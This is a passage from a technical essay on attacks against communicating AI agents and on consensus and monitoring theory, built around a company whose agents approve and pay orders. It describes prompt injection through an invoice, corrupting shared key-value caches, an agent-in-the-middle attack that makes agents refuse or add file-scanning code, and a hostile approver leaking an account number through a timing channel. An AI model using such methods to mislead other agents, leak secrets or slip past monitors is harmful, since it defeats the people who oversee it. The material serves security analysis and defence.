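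The ACP result mainly shows the danger of making security optional. Louck and colleagues rated the protocol's design as strong against tampering because it supports signatures on each part of a message. But their simulated service, which checked messages incompletely, accepted altered and repeated ones. A service that enforced every signature should have rejected the altered messages.

The study gives A2A the worst overall score, with twelve weaknesses it calls "confirmed" because the researchers found them in the literature. That score cannot be used to rank A2A against software that they actually attacked.

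The findings also describe the protocols as they stood in 2025. ACP's developers had already announced a merger with A2A when the study appeared, and A2A has added signed Agent Cards. The CORAL results apply to the server code of that time. The researchers published their attack program, so anyone considering a newer version can repeat the two identity tests.

### Signed but misleading messages

Language models create a problem that none of these checks can solve. Suppose a prompt injection in the supplier's invoice leads the approver to approve an order it should have refused. The approval is genuine, new and correctly signed. The payment agent follows the company's rules by accepting it, and "no payment without prior approval" still holds.

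The attack breaks a requirement that the company may never have written down, such as "the approver approves only orders within the purchasing policy". It also breaks the hypersafety requirement that the invoice's closing text not affect the decision. A signature can show who sent a message and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the sender had good reasons for writing it. Conventional programs can also make bad decisions from bad data, but agents add a new risk because almost any text they read may work as an instruction.

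In AP2, the merchant signs the final contents of the shopping cart, and the user's mandates for the purchase and the payment both contain a hash of that signed cart, so nobody can use the payment mandate for a different cart. If the user is present, a separate display that does not use a language model shows the details and asks for consent. If the user will be absent, they sign a mandate with limits in advance, and the shopping agent later signs the specific purchase with its own key.

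All of this protects the transaction after somebody has signed it. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) points out that it does not protect the product descriptions, tool results and A2A messages that lead up to the signature. Suppose a user authorises up to 1,500 dollars for a good laptop, and a dishonest product description persuades the shopping agent to buy a poor one for 1,499 dollars. The price is within the limit and every signature is valid, but the user has not got what they wanted.

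Aviv and colleagues analysed the April 2026 version, which already included the new replay defences, and listed 48 threats. They found no complete public deployment, so they built their own test system and demonstrated attacks covering the eight threats they rated most serious. The demonstrations show that the attacks can work, but not how common they would be in real shops.

A company can reduce the damage by taking some decisions away from the language model. An ordinary program could compare the account number with a list of known suppliers, refuse amounts above a limit and send orders from new suppliers to a person. These rules hold whatever the invoice contains. They cannot prevent every bad purchase, because the model must still make some decisions to be useful.

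### Agents that exchange internal states

In some research systems, agents send each other their key-value caches instead of text. The cache stores a language model's intermediate results for everything it has read, which the model uses to produce the next word. The receiving agent continues from the sender's cache. This saves the work of writing and rereading messages, but people and text filters cannot read what the agents exchange.

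*Out of Sight, Not Out of Mind* reports an attack on such a system. The researchers ran the same questions with and without a misleading text and kept the cases where the text turned a right answer into a wrong one. They then measured how the text had changed the model's internal states and extracted a common pattern. Adding this pattern to the cache during a run without the misleading text made the agents fail again.

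The main experiments used four agents running Qwen3-4B. Without an attack, they answered 87.0% of a set of school mathematics problems correctly. When the researchers added a pattern found by simple statistics to the cache passed from the first agent to the second, accuracy fell to 43.4%. Random changes of the same size left accuracy at about 88%. A pattern trained to cause errors, added at another handoff, reduced accuracy to as low as 2.7%.

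These are the strongest results from a search over many settings. For the statistical pattern, the median accuracy over all usable settings was 81.0%, so most changes did little harm. The attacker also needs access to the running system's internal memory, which outsiders rarely have. MCP and A2A agents usually exchange text, files and structured data, so the attack does not apply to most current traffic.

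A detector that monitored the caches without knowing the attack pattern, set to raise false alarms about 5% of the time, caught 84.9% of the weakest statistical attacks on the whole cache and 94.4% of those at twice the strength. It caught only 4.7% of equally weak changes to an agent's own internal state, no more than its false-alarm rate.

Authentication can detect changes made to a cache in transit, just as it can for text. *Latent-in-the-Middle* (2026) describes an earlier defence that authenticates these handoffs with a secret key, and *KVMARK* (2026) proposes a fragile watermark, a hidden mark that is destroyed if the cache is altered. But a correctly authenticated cache can still mislead its recipient. When two agents use different models, another program has to translate the cache between them. *Latent-in-the-Middle* finds that this translation can change which requests the second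 agent refuses, even without an attacker. An attacker can also exploit the handoff without writing to the cache directly, for example by corrupting the data used to tune the translator.

Caches may also reveal more than the sender intends. *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) argues that the opacity of caches does not make them safer, and cites research in which attackers recovered information from a model's internal states. According to *Latent-in-the-Middle*, someone with access to a cache can reconstruct the text that produced it, even after the cache is translated for another model. If the payment agent passed its cache to the approver, the approver might recover details of other orders that the payment agent had read. Encrypting the connection would not prevent this, because the approver is the intended recipient. *LCGuard* (2026) instead transforms caches before agents share them, to try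 to remove sensitive information while keeping what the recipient needs.

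## Cases that are hard to classify

The blocked approval delays an answer and the forged approval causes an unapproved payment, so in both cases the harm matches what the attacker did to the message. In other attacks, a missing message leads to a forbidden payment, or a false message leaves the buyer without a real answer. The outcome then depends on what the receiving agent does when a message is missing or unacceptable.

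### A dropped cancellation

Suppose the buyer cancels its order after 20 seconds, but an attacker discards the cancellation. At 30 seconds the payment agent receives the approval and pays. Every message that arrived was genuine, and the buyer gets its answer within the minute. But the payment violates the safety property "no payment after the buyer has cancelled".

In this case, a required message failed to arrive, as in a liveness attack, but the harm was a forbidden act, as in a safety attack. If the company reworded the rule as "no payment after the payment agent has received a cancellation", the attacker would break no rule, but the company would still have paid 5,000 dollars for something it did not want.

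Smyth and Pironti (2013) demonstrated the same pattern with sign-out requests on shared computers in *Truncating TLS Connections to Violate Beliefs in Web Applications*. One target was Helios, an online voting system that lets people vote repeatedly and counts only their last ballot. After a vote, Helios displayed a page saying the voter was logged out, although the browser had not yet sent the sign-out request. An attacker who blocked that request could then use the same computer to replace the voter's ballot. Similar attacks gave full control of Microsoft Live accounts and about five minutes of access to Gmail.

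These sites confirmed the sign-out before it had happened. Smyth and Pironti suggest chaining the requests, so that the user sees the confirmation only after the last service has ended its session. A buyer agent can likewise treat a cancellation as pending until the payment agent confirms it. Waiting for confirmation does not stop the payment, but the buyer then knows to try another route, such as calling the bank.

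### Failing open and failing closed

The payment agent expects a reply from the approver, so it can notice when none comes. If an attacker drops the reply, a fail-closed agent refuses the order, and the attack only prevents a purchase. A fail-open agent pays, so the same attack causes an unapproved payment.

MITRE's *CWE-636*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, defines failing open as falling back, after an error, to a less secure state than other available options. Designers usually do this to keep a product working and reduce support costs. MITRE's example is a network switch, which normally sends traffic only to the machine it is meant for. If an attacker overfills the switch's address table, the switch may start sending traffic to every machine, including the attacker's. The flood then exposes messages, although attackers normally use floods to make a service unavailable.

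Agent software has such flaws too. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* includes a June 2026 advisory, since withdrawn as a duplicate, about the agent program OpenClaw, whose handlers for the chat service Mattermost could fail open when a message lacked its channel type. GCVE also lists a library for signed tokens that accepted tokens with critical conditions it did not understand, although the standard requires it to reject them. A payment agent with this flaw might treat "approved, subject to condition X" as "approved".

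Failing closed does not help with a dropped cancellation. Most buyers never cancel, so the payment agent treats silence as normal and pays. An agent that fails closed on approvals can therefore still fail open on cancellations, withdrawals and sign-outs. The company can fix this by having the payment agent request a final signed confirmation from the buyer just before paying. An attacker who drops messages can then only stop the payment. However, this adds two messages per purchase, and each gives the attacker another chance to block an honest order.

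### Truncated messages

An attacker can also change what a message means by removing its end. Smyth and Pironti describe a bank transfer to "Charlie's Angels" that TLS sends in two fragments, with the break after "Charlie". The attacker lets the first fragment through unaltered and drops the second, without breaking the encryption, and the bank pays Charlie.

TLS needs a proper close to guarantee that the receiver has everything the sender wrote. After an abrupt end, it guarantees only that the receiver has the beginning. The bank's server in the example ignores both the abrupt ending and the stated length of the request. Smyth and Pironti recommend checking the length and making transfers only after a proper close.

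Truncation can also break confidentiality. A website often identifies a logged-in user by a cookie, a piece of text that the browser sends back with each request. The site can mark the cookie "secure" so that the browser never sends it unencrypted, but this mark comes after the cookie's value. In *Triple Handshakes and Cookie Cutters*, Bhargavan, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues cut the site's response between the value and the mark, by adjusting the length of earlier text in the response. The browser stored the cookie without the mark, and the attacker could then direct the user to an unencrypted address and read the cookie.

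At the company, the approver might write "approved, but pay only after delivery". If the payment agent acts on the text as it arrives, an attacker who cuts the message after "approved" can cause an early payment. A signature over the whole message prevents this if the payment agent waits for the signature before acting.

### Blocked revocation checks

Suppose a thief has copied the approver's private key. The company revokes the certificate that links the key to the approver, but the payment agent has to find out about the revocation. It can check the certificate's status with the issuer through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). The thief sends a forged approval and blocks the OCSP query.

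*No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014), a post by the browser engineer Adam Langley on the blog ImperialViolet, describes two ways a browser can respond when a revocation check gets no answer. It can accept the certificate, which is called soft-fail, or reject it, which is called hard-fail. Browsers used soft-fail, partly because checks often fail for innocent reasons, such as a hotel network that blocks them until the guest logs in. Hard-fail would also have made the certificate issuers' servers attractive targets, since taking one down would have made many websites inaccessible.

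Soft-fail gives browsers little protection. An attacker must be able to intercept the victim's traffic to misuse a stolen website key, and can then usually block the revocation query too. ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012) compares soft-fail to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". An attacker who cannot block the query may instead replay a signed "still valid" answer from before the revocation, since such answers remain valid for days.

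The payment agent's position is somewhat better. Langley makes an exception for signed programs and documents, which an attacker can email without intercepting anything. A soft-fail check helps there because it forces the attacker to control the victim's traffic. A thief can likewise send a forged approval from anywhere, so even a soft-fail check stops thieves who cannot interfere with the payment agent's queries.

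Browser makers have since looked for ways to avoid the live query. Chrome began sending its users lists of important revocations. An attacker has to block these updates continuously from the moment of revocation, but needs to block a live query only during the attack. Mozilla's *CRLite* describes a fuller version, in which Firefox stores a compressed list of all revoked certificates and updates it every 12 hours. This takes about 300 kilobytes a day, half as much as Chrome's recent lists, which cover about 1% of revocations. Mozilla's *CA/Revocation Checking in Firefox* states a preference for hard-fail wherever possible. Langley objected to hard-fail mainly because it made every connection depend on a distant server, and a local list removes that dependence.

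Another solution is to let permission expire. McPherrin (2026), in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, announced Let's Encrypt certificates that last 160 hours, and gave the unreliability of revocation as a reason. Once the company stops renewing the certificate, a thief can use a stolen key for at most that long, compared with up to 90 days for a standard Let's Encrypt certificate. According to Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*, industry rules will limit all such certificates to 47 days from March 2029. Expiry fails closed, because permission ends if a renewal is missing, while a missing revocation leaves it in force. But an attacker who can block renewals for long enough can shut out an honest approver.

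### False endings

A forged message can prevent a genuine one from having any effect. Suppose an attacker forges a message from the payment agent telling the buyer that the task has failed. The buyer stops waiting, because failure ends an A2A task, and may place the order again. If the payment agent was still working on the first order, the company pays twice.

The buyer can detect this forgery if the payment agent signs its messages, but signatures do not protect the connection that carries the messages. Smyth and Pironti stopped the Gmail sign-out with a TCP reset, a short network message that aborts a connection and that TLS does not authenticate. The browser ignored the abrupt end of the connection, whereas it would have hung if the traffic had been dropped. In this attack, a false message kept legitimate messages from getting through, which left an account open to the attacker.

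### Refusals and targeted changes in one experiment

*Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tests how well one attacker can pursue both kinds of goal. The attacker, an "agent-in-the-middle", intercepts the messages sent to a single victim agent. It knows the group's task, but not how the agents are connected or which models they run. A language model reads each intercepted message, judges how well its last instruction worked, and writes a new instruction suited to the victim's role. The victim's replies then influence the other agents.

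The denial-of-service goal was met if the group ended by declining to help. The targeted goal was met on multiple-choice questions if the group shifted its answer by four letters, for example from A to E, and on programming problems if it added a function that scanned the names of the user's files. The researchers used GPT-4o agents in AutoGen and Camel, with four arrangements of agents in each. The table averages the success rates over these eight combinations.

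| Task | Denial of service | Targeted change |
|---|---|---|
| Biology questions | 95% | 60% |
| Physics questions | 86% | 61% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 85% | 91% |
| Programming (MBPP) | 77% | 90% |

He and colleagues write that denial succeeded more often than the targeted attack on all tasks, but their figures show this only for the questions. On programming problems, the targeted attack did better in 15 of 16 comparisons. They suggest that the other agents readily accept an extra function because the program still works, while a changed answer is easier to notice. A false account number in an otherwise normal order seems more like the extra function.

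Denial needed less persuasion than the targeted change. On the biology questions, with AutoGen agents arranged in a tree, the least persuasive version of the attack achieved denial 79.8% of the time and the targeted change 19.5% of the time. The most persuasive version raised these rates to 93.7% and 40.7%. Success also varied with speaking order. When all AutoGen agents could see each other's messages, the targeted attack on biology questions succeeded 43.9% of the time against the second speaker and 95.3% against the third, who spoke last.

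The researchers also tried the targeted attack on MetaGPT and ChatDev. It succeeded at least 75% of the time against MetaGPT, which passes work along a chain without any monitoring. Against ChatDev, it succeeded 45% to 69% of the time through the agents directly involved in coding, but never through the agents playing the chief executive and the chief product officer, because ChatDev fixes the goal and output of each phase.

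Denial was easier to detect, however, since a group that suddenly declines an ordinary request attracts attention. When Yan and colleagues repeated both attacks to compare them with their own, the denial version had a lower stealth score than the targeted version in all 18 settings, averaging 21% compared with 36%.

Denial of service, as He and colleagues use the term, would not always be a liveness attack at the company. A student who asks a biology question and gets a refusal has not received the required answer. But "refused" is a legitimate answer to a purchase order, and the buyer may receive it within 60 seconds. The attack would instead violate a safety property such as "the payment agent refuses only orders that the approver has refused".

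### Blocking a service to send a secret

Yu and Gligor describe how a program can leak information by denying a service to another program at agreed times. Suppose a hostile approver knows a supplier's account number, but the company prevents it from contacting outsiders. The approver and an outside accomplice use the same currency-conversion service. At the start of each minute, the approver floods the service to signal a 1 or leaves it alone to signal a 0. The accomplice requests a conversion every minute and notes whether the reply is slow.

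A ten-digit account number has 10¹⁰ possible values, so it fits in 34 bits (2³⁴ is about 17 billion), and the approver can send it in 34 minutes. If ordinary traffic makes the accomplice misread one bit in ten, the approver can send every bit three times and the accomplice can take the majority. This lowers the error rate to 2.8% per bit but lengthens the transmission to 102 minutes. The service may meet all its guarantees throughout. If it guarantees a reply within ten seconds, for example, a two-second delay is within the limit but easy to measure.

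Yu and Gligor argue that denial of service is distinct from disclosure, even though any denial could carry a yes-or-no answer in this way. If that made denial a form of disclosure, integrity problems would be one too, because every loss of integrity denies somebody the correct information. Yet analysts treat integrity problems as distinct from disclosure. Yu and Gligor add that the disclosure models of their time could not express a guarantee of access.

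A simpler reason to also keep the delay and the leak separate is that a delay can occur without a leak. An outsider who knows no secret can flood the service and make legitimate users wait just as long without revealing anything. The leak occurs because the timing is linked to the secret.

### Defences that help the other kind of attack

Signatures turn some safety attacks into liveness attacks. If an attacker changes a signed order, the payment agent discards it, so the attacker can't redirect the money, but the buyer gets no answer.

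Strict checks can also reject honest messages. Suppose approvals expire 30 seconds after the approver signs them, and the approver's clock is 40 seconds slow. Every approval then reaches the payment agent at least ten seconds after it has expired. An attacker who can set the clock back can therefore block all purchases without interfering with any message. A longer validity period would allow for the slow clock, but would also give an attacker more time to use an approval that the approver has withdrawn.

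Retries create a similar conflict. If the company accepts every repeated order, an attacker can replay old ones, but if it rejects them all, an honest buyer may not get an answer. The company can largely avoid this problem if the buyer uses the same order number when retrying and the payment agent answers a repeat with the receipt it has already stored.

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo, 2025) examines protocols in which a leader proposes an answer and the other agents vote on it. If the proposal does not reach the quorum, the group starts another round, often with a new leader. If the company's agents chose a supplier this way and each round took 25 seconds, two hostile leaders in a row would use up 50 seconds, and even an honest third leader would miss the 60-second deadline. Lowering the quorum produces decisions sooner but lets more poor proposals through.

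Jo's alternative, DecentLLMs, has no leader. Worker agents propose answers in parallel, and evaluator agents score every answer. The system combines the scores by taking their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the evaluators' score lists, so that a few extreme scores have little influence. It then picks the answer with the best combined score.

DecentLLMs answered 71 of 100 difficult exam questions correctly, compared with 64 for voting with a two-thirds quorum and 50 for a simple majority. It reached consensus in about 221 seconds regardless of how many agents were hostile, while the time for leader-based protocols grew almost in proportion to the number of hostile agents. Both comparisons show how badly leader-based protocols can do rather than how they usually perform, because the accuracy figures assume that the leader proposes roughly the worst answer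 that could still win the vote, and the timings assume that hostile leaders come one after another.

DecentLLMs also depends on a synchronous network, in which every message arrives within a known maximum time. An attacker who can delay messages beyond that limit breaks the assumption behind its quick decisions. The system also needs enough honest evaluators. In one test with eight honest evaluators, it chose an honest worker's answer when there were up to six hostile evaluators, but chose the hostile worker's answer when there were seven. Even honest evaluators made mistakes, and in one example they scored a wrong answer well above a correct one.

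### Recording capability, property and consequence

A single label cannot describe attacks whose means and effects differ. Some existing schemes already separate parts of the description. MITRE records which area of security a weakness violates separately from its technical impact, and He and colleagues describe what their attacker can do separately from its goals. For attacks on communicating agents, an analyst can record three things:

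1. **The attacker's capability.** This includes the attacker's position and what it does to messages, such as dropping, altering or forging them.
2. **The first property broken.** The analyst lists the company's rules and follows the execution until one of them is beyond repair. If this never happens, the analyst checks whether some required event never comes. If a single execution breaks no rule, the analyst compares several to look for a leak.
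3. **The worst consequence.** The analyst follows the attack further, taking into account what each agent does on silence or error, to find the most serious harm it can cause.

An attack is named after the first property it breaks. Here, breaking any rule that forbids something counts as a safety attack. This extends the definition slightly, since an attacker can break such a rule without forging, altering or exposing a message.

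| Case | Capability | First property broken | Worst consequence | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped cancellation | Drop the buyer's messages | No payment after cancellation | Unwanted payment | Safety |
| Truncated approval | Cut a connection | No action on an incomplete message | Payment before delivery | Safety |
| Blocked revocation check | Use a stolen key and block queries | No reliance on a revoked key | Repeated unapproved payments | Safety |
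| False "failed" message | Forge the payment agent's messages | No false status reports | Double payment | Safety |
| Blocking as a signal | Know a secret and flood a shared service | No influence of secrets on what outsiders see | Disclosed account number | Safety |
| Altered order that fails its signature check | Change messages in transit | Answer within 60 seconds | No purchase | Liveness |
| Hostile leaders, high quorum | Lead several rounds | Answer within 60 seconds | No purchase | Liveness |
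| Hostile leader, low quorum | Lead one round | No choice of a clearly worse offer | Overpriced purchase | Safety |

An attack's type depends on which rules the company has written down. If the company also required every cancellation to arrive within five seconds, a dropped cancellation might break that rule before the payment was made, and would then count as a liveness attack. Similarly, flooding the conversion service is a liveness attack if the delays exceed the promised waiting time before the accomplice has learned anything. Two analysts with different lists of rules may therefore disagree about the type, but they can still agree on the capability and the worst consequence.

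The company also has to repeat the classification when it changes how an agent responds to silence. If the payment agent starts requiring a final confirmation from the buyer, an attacker can no longer cause an unwanted payment by dropping the buyer's messages. The attack now breaks the 60-second deadline first, and its worst consequence is a missed purchase.

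## Why availability and integrity are analysed separately

Requiring a final confirmation from the buyer prevents some unwanted payments but can cause missed purchases, so one design decision can affect both integrity and availability. Analysts still tend to study the two separately, with different attacker models and different limits on how many agents may be hostile. Their reasons concern the network, quorum size, what monitors can do, the evidence an attack leaves, and the chances of recovery. These arguments come from work on conventional programs and apply unevenly to language models, which may answer the same question differently each time.

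### Proofs against an attacker who controls the network

A Dolev–Yao attacker has full control of the network and can discard every message, so no protocol can guarantee that the buyer gets an answer. But a payment agent that pays only after checking a signed approval keeps the rule "no payment without prior approval" however many messages the attacker discards. Researchers can therefore prove secrecy and authenticity against this attacker, but they have to assume a weaker one to prove anything about delivery.

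Urquiza, Alturki and colleagues (2020), in *Resource and Timing Aspects of Security Protocols*, consider this attacker too powerful for studying availability. Every protocol would fail an analysis that allowed such an attacker, so the analysis could not help a designer choose between protocols.

This difference arguably comes from the model, since few real attackers can block everything. Researchers have therefore designed weaker attackers for studying availability. *An intruder model for verifying liveness in security protocols* (2006) describes one that, for a certain class of liveness properties, is equivalent to a Dolev–Yao attacker who can delay messages but not forever. The model's main application is fair exchange, in which two parties swap things such as a payment and a receipt, and neither should end up with both. Many fair exchange protocols let an honest party turn to a trusted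 third party if the other party stops responding, which only works if messages to the third party eventually arrive.

In *A Novel Approach for Reasoning about Liveness in Cryptographic Protocols*, Backes, Dreier and colleagues (2017) gave the first computer-assisted method for proving liveness without limiting the number of sessions or the size of messages. They applied it to two well-studied fair exchange protocols, found new attacks that earlier analyses with such limits had missed, and proved that corrected versions were fair and timely. For a protocol used in industrial control systems, they proved that all messages eventually arrive in order. A proof that messages eventually arrive has to assume that the attacker cannot block the channel forever.

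Urquiza and colleagues instead model an attacker who can use only a fixed amount of resources in any period and whose actions each take time. This model covers attacks that need little traffic, such as Slowloris. The attacker sends a web server 300 to 400 incomplete requests, each of which occupies one of the server's workers, and sends a little more of each request just before it times out. With 400 requests and a typical timeout of 40 seconds, about ten small messages per second keep the server busy. Urquiza and colleagues prove that no program can decide in every case whether such an attacker can deny a service. A program can decide this for systems whose steps never increase the amount of stored information, but it may take a very long time.

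There are also mathematical reasons to prove safety and liveness separately. Liveness proofs usually assume a fair scheduler, which delivers every message at some point in an infinite execution. *Polynomial Liveness* (Backes, Pfitzmann and colleagues, 2005) explains that this assumption does not suit most cryptographic protocols, because their proofs have to limit the length of an execution. Without this limit, an attacker could try every key. *A Lattice-Theoretic Characterization of Safety and Liveness* (Manolios and Trefler, 2003) adds that automatic methods for safety often fail for liveness. For some systems with infinitely many states, a program can determine whether a safety property can be violated, but not whether a fair execution exists.

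All these proofs assume that an honest agent is a fixed program. This is true of the software that encrypts, signs and sends an agent's messages, but not of the language model that writes them. A model that obeys a hidden instruction may copy an order into a message to an outsider, even if nobody has broken the encryption. Reliable channels also guarantee less for language models than for conventional programs, because a model may receive every message and still not reach a decision, as happened in many of the groups that Berdoz and colleagues tested.

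### Why one silent process can prevent a decision

Reliable message delivery is not enough to guarantee a decision. In *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985) considered processes that each start with a 0 or a 1 and must agree on one of the two. Every message arrives exactly once but may take any length of time. The processes are deterministic and have no synchronised clocks, so they cannot use timeouts, and at most one may stop without notice. Fischer and colleagues proved that no protocol can rule out conflicting decisions, allow both outcomes and also guarantee a decision in every execution.

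They call a state of the whole system bivalent if both outcomes are still possible. The proof has three steps.

1. At least one starting state is bivalent. If none were, some starting state that always led to 0 would differ in only one process's initial value from a state that always led to 1. If that process stopped immediately, the others could not tell the two states apart and would make the same decision in both, which is a contradiction.
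2. From any bivalent state, the network can deliver any given waiting message at a moment that leaves the system bivalent, perhaps after other messages. Otherwise, a step by a single process would settle the outcome. If that process stopped just then, the others would have to decide without knowing whether it had taken the step.
3. The network repeats this forever, always choosing the oldest message for the next process in line. Every message arrives and every process keeps working, but nobody ever decides.

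No process stops in this endless execution. Processes wait because they cannot tell whether another process has crashed or is only slow. If processes can fail only before the protocol begins, the problem disappears, and Fischer and colleagues give a protocol that works whenever a majority of processes are running at the start.

The theorem supports analysing availability and integrity separately because it allows a protocol to guarantee that no two processes ever decide differently, but not to guarantee as well that they decide. However, the theorem assumes processes without clocks, and real agents have them. Fischer and colleagues write that their result does not make the problem unsolvable in practice, and suggest more realistic timing assumptions or a weaker requirement, such as a decision with probability 1.

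Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer supplied the timing assumptions in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (1988). In one version of their model, messages may be late or lost until the global stabilization time, a moment the processes do not know. After that, every message arrives within a known maximum delay Δ. The protocol must be safe throughout, but it has to reach a decision only if the network eventually stabilises.

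Dwork and colleagues show that if a protocol works in every execution in which the network stabilises, its safety needs no separate proof for networks that never stabilise. Suppose two processes decide differently in an execution in which the network never stabilises. The conflict occurs at some definite point, and the network could have stabilised right after it. That would give an execution with both a stable network and a conflict, which contradicts the assumption that the protocol works. The argument has no counterpart for liveness because it relies on a violation of safety always showing in a finite prefix of the execution. DISC's award citation for the work, *The 2007 Edsger W. Dijkstra Prize in Distributed Computing* (2007), credits it with helping researchers understand that a system can stay safe at all times and make progress when the network is stable.

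The impossibility theorem covers only deterministic processes. Random choices do not rule out an endless execution, but they can reduce its probability to zero if the protocol uses them correctly. A protocol cannot rely on the variation in a language model's answers for this, because an attacker may be able to influence it and it may move the group away from agreement. A designer who wants the benefit of randomness has to add proper coin flips to the protocol.

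Partial synchrony describes groups of agents better, but most of the delay may come from the language model rather than the network. Dwork and colleagues also studied processors whose relative speeds have no known limit at first, and found that this did not change how many faults a protocol could tolerate. However, their guarantee that the protocol reaches a decision holds only if the speeds eventually settle. An attacker who can keep making a model write long, useless text can prevent the speeds from settling.

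### Two limits from one quorum

Suppose the company replaces its single approver with n approvers, and a decision to approve or refuse needs q matching votes. Some approvers may stay silent, and others may equivocate by voting both ways.

If f approvers are silent, the remaining n − f have to be enough for a quorum:

q ≤ n − f

For consistency, no order should receive both q votes to approve and q votes to refuse. Any two groups of q approvers have at least 2q − n members in common. An honest approver votes only once on each order, so every member that the two groups share must be an equivocator. With e equivocators, conflicting decisions are impossible if

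2q − n > e

If e = f, the first condition gives 2q − n ≤ n − 2f, and the second requires 2q − n > f. Both can hold only if n − 2f > f, or n > 3f. If approvers can fail only by going silent, e is 0 and the same steps give n > 2f. Dwork and colleagues proved these limits for partial synchrony in general, and found that signatures do not improve the n > 3f limit. If every message arrives within a known time, protocols with signatures can tolerate any number of Byzantine members.

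With ten approvers, the company can choose among these quorums:

| Votes needed | Silent approvers tolerated | Equivocating approvers tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 1 |
| 7 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 2 | 5 |
| 9 | 1 | 7 |
| 10 | 0 | 9 |

Each vote added to the quorum lets the company tolerate two more equivocators but one fewer silent approver. With a quorum of nine, an attacker must control eight approvers to produce conflicting decisions but only two to prevent any decision. No single number describes how many hostile approvers this group can withstand. *Beyond Optimal Fault Tolerance* (2025) therefore defines consistency resilience and liveness resilience separately, each as the largest hostile share of the group for which that guarantee still holds.

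The last column of the table assumes that the equivocators keep voting. With a quorum of nine, seven hostile approvers cannot create a conflict, but they can still stop all purchases by not voting.

Vander Vos, Sonnino and colleagues (2025) deliberately use this imbalance in *BlueBottle*, a design for blockchains, which are shared records of transactions that many computers keep in agreement. Its core group has 5f + 1 voting members and a quorum of 4f + 1, so with f = 2 there are 11 members and a quorum is nine votes. Three silent members can stall the group, but six equivocators cannot produce two conflicting checkpoints, which are confirmations that take four message delays. A faster confirmation takes two message delays and is safe with at most two hostile members. If the company used such a system, it could accept the fast confirmation for a 50-dollar order and wait for the checkpoint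 before sending 5,000 dollars.

The main weakness of this argument is that both limits depend on the same quorum size, q. Calculating the limits separately is useful, but two teams cannot choose q independently.

Varying answers affect the two limits differently. Consistency requires only that each honest approver vote at most once on each order, which the software around the model can ensure. Progress also requires enough honest approvers to vote the same way. Suppose each one approves a good order 90% of the time, independently of the others. If all ten are honest, a good order gets at least seven approvals 98.7% of the time, but at least nine only 73.6% of the time. If three hostile approvers are silent and the quorum is seven, all seven honest ones must approve, which happens 47.8% of the time. The group therefore tolerates three silent approvers, as listed in the table, only in the sense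 that a decision remains possible.

Approvers that run on the same model will probably not err independently. A hidden instruction in an invoice might cause all of them to approve a bad order. No agent would have voted twice, so the decision would be consistent, but it would be wrong. Honest agents that make mistakes may also use up much of the allowance for hostile ones. In its main experiments, *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* used groups of seven with one adversary and two weak but honest agents, and counted all three as Byzantine. That is one more than the classical limit for a group of seven. The limit does not apply directly, because those agents were improving their answers rather than making one binding decision, but a company that sets a quorum would have to count weak agents too.

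### What a monitor can enforce

A monitor observes what a program does and intervenes when the program is about to break a rule. It does not need to predict or explain the program's behaviour, which makes it attractive for language models.

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) proves that monitors that can only halt a program can enforce only safety properties. Such a monitor observes one execution at a time, so it cannot enforce a rule that compares several. If the execution so far breaks the rule, the monitor has to halt the program even if a later step might have repaired the violation, because the program might never take that step. The monitor also has to reject a bad execution after a finite number of steps. Only safety properties meet all three conditions.

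A monitor that can only halt agents can enforce "no payment without prior approval". It keeps a list of approved orders and halts the payment agent before it pays an order that is not on the list. The monitor cannot enforce "every order eventually gets an answer", because halting an agent never produces an answer.

Schneider notes that monitors cannot enforce every safety property. For example, the 60-second deadline is formally a safety property, but a monitor cannot enforce it because halting the agent does not stop time from passing. When several halting monitors watch the same agent, they enforce all their safety rules together. However, each one may also halt the agent before it answers, so adding monitors can only make answers rarer. A monitor that permits no actions enforces every rule that only forbids actions, but it also prevents the agent from doing any work for the company.

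The argument is weaker for more powerful monitors. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies monitors that can also suppress a program's actions and insert others. These monitors can enforce any reasonable "infinite renewal" property, which an infinite execution satisfies exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes do. This class includes all safety properties and some liveness properties.

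For example, a company might require that the payment agent keep returning to a state in which every payment has a ledger entry. This is a liveness property because a missing entry could always be written later. The monitor holds back each payment until the agent also tries to write the entry, and then releases both. If the agent never writes the entry, the payment never leaves the company. The rule holds in both cases, but in the second the supplier receives no money.

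A monitor could also answer an overdue order itself by sending "refused". In Ligatti and colleagues' model, a monitor reacts only when the program attempts an action, so it would need some other event, such as a clock tick, to act when an agent stops responding. Even then, it could not supply the approver's judgement or force the network to deliver its answer. A more powerful monitor can therefore prevent endless waiting without making the purchase succeed.

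The result also distinguishes between formal classes rather than security goals. For example, correcting a wrong receipt is a matter of integrity, but a monitor that can only halt an agent cannot ensure that someone eventually corrects it.

For agents built on language models, Schneider's argument holds where an ordinary program can recognise the relevant actions. Such a program can recognise a payment made without approval, but it may not recognise an unwise purchase. The monitor must also keep a record of earlier actions because, as *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* stresses, harm can result from a series of actions that are each authorised. One of Schneider's examples is a rule against such a series, which forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file, although either action is allowed by itself. But if one agent reads the file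 and another sends its contents to an outsider, monitors that each watch only one agent may miss the violation. Enforcing the rule then requires a monitor that can follow the information from one agent to the other.

### Proving who is at fault

If an approver signs both "approved" and "refused" for the same order, anyone who holds the two messages can prove that both were signed with its key. If nothing arrives from the approver, its messages may have been lost. Dwork and colleagues warn against treating a late message as a fault of the sender or the receiver. If the assumed maximum delay is too short, a protocol may soon count every member as faulty.

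BlueBottle therefore has two procedures for assigning blame. A larger group of guards, which includes the core members, watches the core.

- **Equivocation.** When a guard finds two conflicting decisions, it compares the members who supported each one. The overlap contains at least f + 1 members, and their own signatures prove that they supported both.
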